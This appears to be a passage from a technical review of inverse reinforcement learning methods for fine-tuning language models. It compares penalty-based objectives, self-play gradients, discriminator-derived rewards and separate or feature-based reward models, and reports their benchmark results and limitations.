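The paper also proves that the reward's error is at most proportional to the policy's error. The proof assumes that the penalty on the reward is strongly convex and that the learned policy's visits exactly match the expert's at the optimum. Under these assumptions, the optimal reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert did, so the theorem gives little assurance about the expert's actual reward.

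### Penalties and comparisons

Earlier experiments had changed the fine-tuning loss itself. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is IQ-Learn's penalty on the implied reward. The models had between 250 million and 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were summarisation, school mathematics and translation. The penalty gave small gains in task performance and larger gains in the variety of responses. Rewarding randomness directly was not a good substitute, because ordinary fine-tuning then lost much of its accuracy. With the penalty, each update took 4% longer than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest model and 31% longer on the largest.

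Training the model on text it generated increased variety further but barely improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can only append tokens, so it can't undo a mistake and has little to learn about recovering from one.

They also checked whether the recovered reward tracks quality, using a version trained partly on the model's own text. These are rank correlations between the total reward of a response and its score:

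| Task | Score | With penalty | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

This is the best evidence that reward learning can recover information that fine-tuning misses. The near-zero correlations for plain fine-tuning seem to conflict with the 70.2% on RM-Bench. One likely reason is that plain fine-tuning leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's rewards. This offset would affect correlations pooled across prompts but cancel out in RM-Bench, which compares responses to the same prompt.

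Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, kept the likelihood objective of supervised fine-tuning but required the policy to be optimal for some reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference model. If any reward is allowed, every policy meets this requirement. In their example with three possible responses and one demonstration, fine-tuning gives the demonstrated response a probability of 1, and their method gives it a lower probability only because they cap the reward.

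They derive a gradient that raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is always zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. With fresh samples, the method is therefore ordinary fine-tuning plus noise. The practical version differs because it reuses samples from an earlier model and gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an existing self-play method which the paper shows is a special case, reached 61.02. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 37.27 to 37.69, while ordinary fine-tuning left it unchanged.

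Li and colleagues trained on only the preferred response from each pair in a preference dataset. On held-out pairs, the fine-tuned model gave the rejected responses higher probability, while both of their methods gave the preferred ones higher probability.

*Inverse-RLignment* explains that a classifier trained to separate demonstrations from a model's own text can succeed by recognising the writer's habits, such as favourite verbs or formatting, and that a model trained on its score will copy those habits. Sun and van der Schaar instead trained the classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from those of the same model before fine-tuning. The classifier's ideal score is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a response, and the same kind of difference later worked in *Beyond Imitation*.

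They used this score to pick the best of many responses from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. On prompts testing harmlessness, the picked response beat the fine-tuned model's usual one 67.7% of the time and lost 17.6%. On prompts testing helpfulness, it won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. Against responses picked by a reward model trained on human preferences, it won more often than it lost on harmlessness (42.2% to 22.7%) but lost more often on helpfulness (31.8% to 38.3%). GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses in its own style.

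### Separate reward models

Sun and van der Schaar trained a separate network, although they could have computed the log-ratio from the two models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives a reason for training a separate network. It reports that rewards computed from a model's probabilities tend to generalise worse than rewards from an added output layer, especially on unfamiliar data, even when the model, training data and loss are the same.

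A separate reward is also easier to reuse. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns token rewards for reasoning from expert solutions, argues that a developer can combine the recovered reward with others to teach a model new abilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a learned reward lets a model depart from the demonstrations while still serving their intent, but requires a harder two-level optimisation. Researchers can also use a reward to study a finished model. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a model trained on human feedback as the expert and fits a reward to its outputs with a maximum-margin loss.

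*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to a small set of features of the whole response. A light classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples using only those features, which gives it fewer ways to recognise an author by wording. The resulting reward is explicit enough for a person to read. It improved responses through both reranking and reinforcement learning, starting from either a base model or a fine-tuned one. The gains over the fine-tuned model suggest that the features added something that fitting the tokens had missed. But the reward can't account for a quality that readers value if the features omit it.
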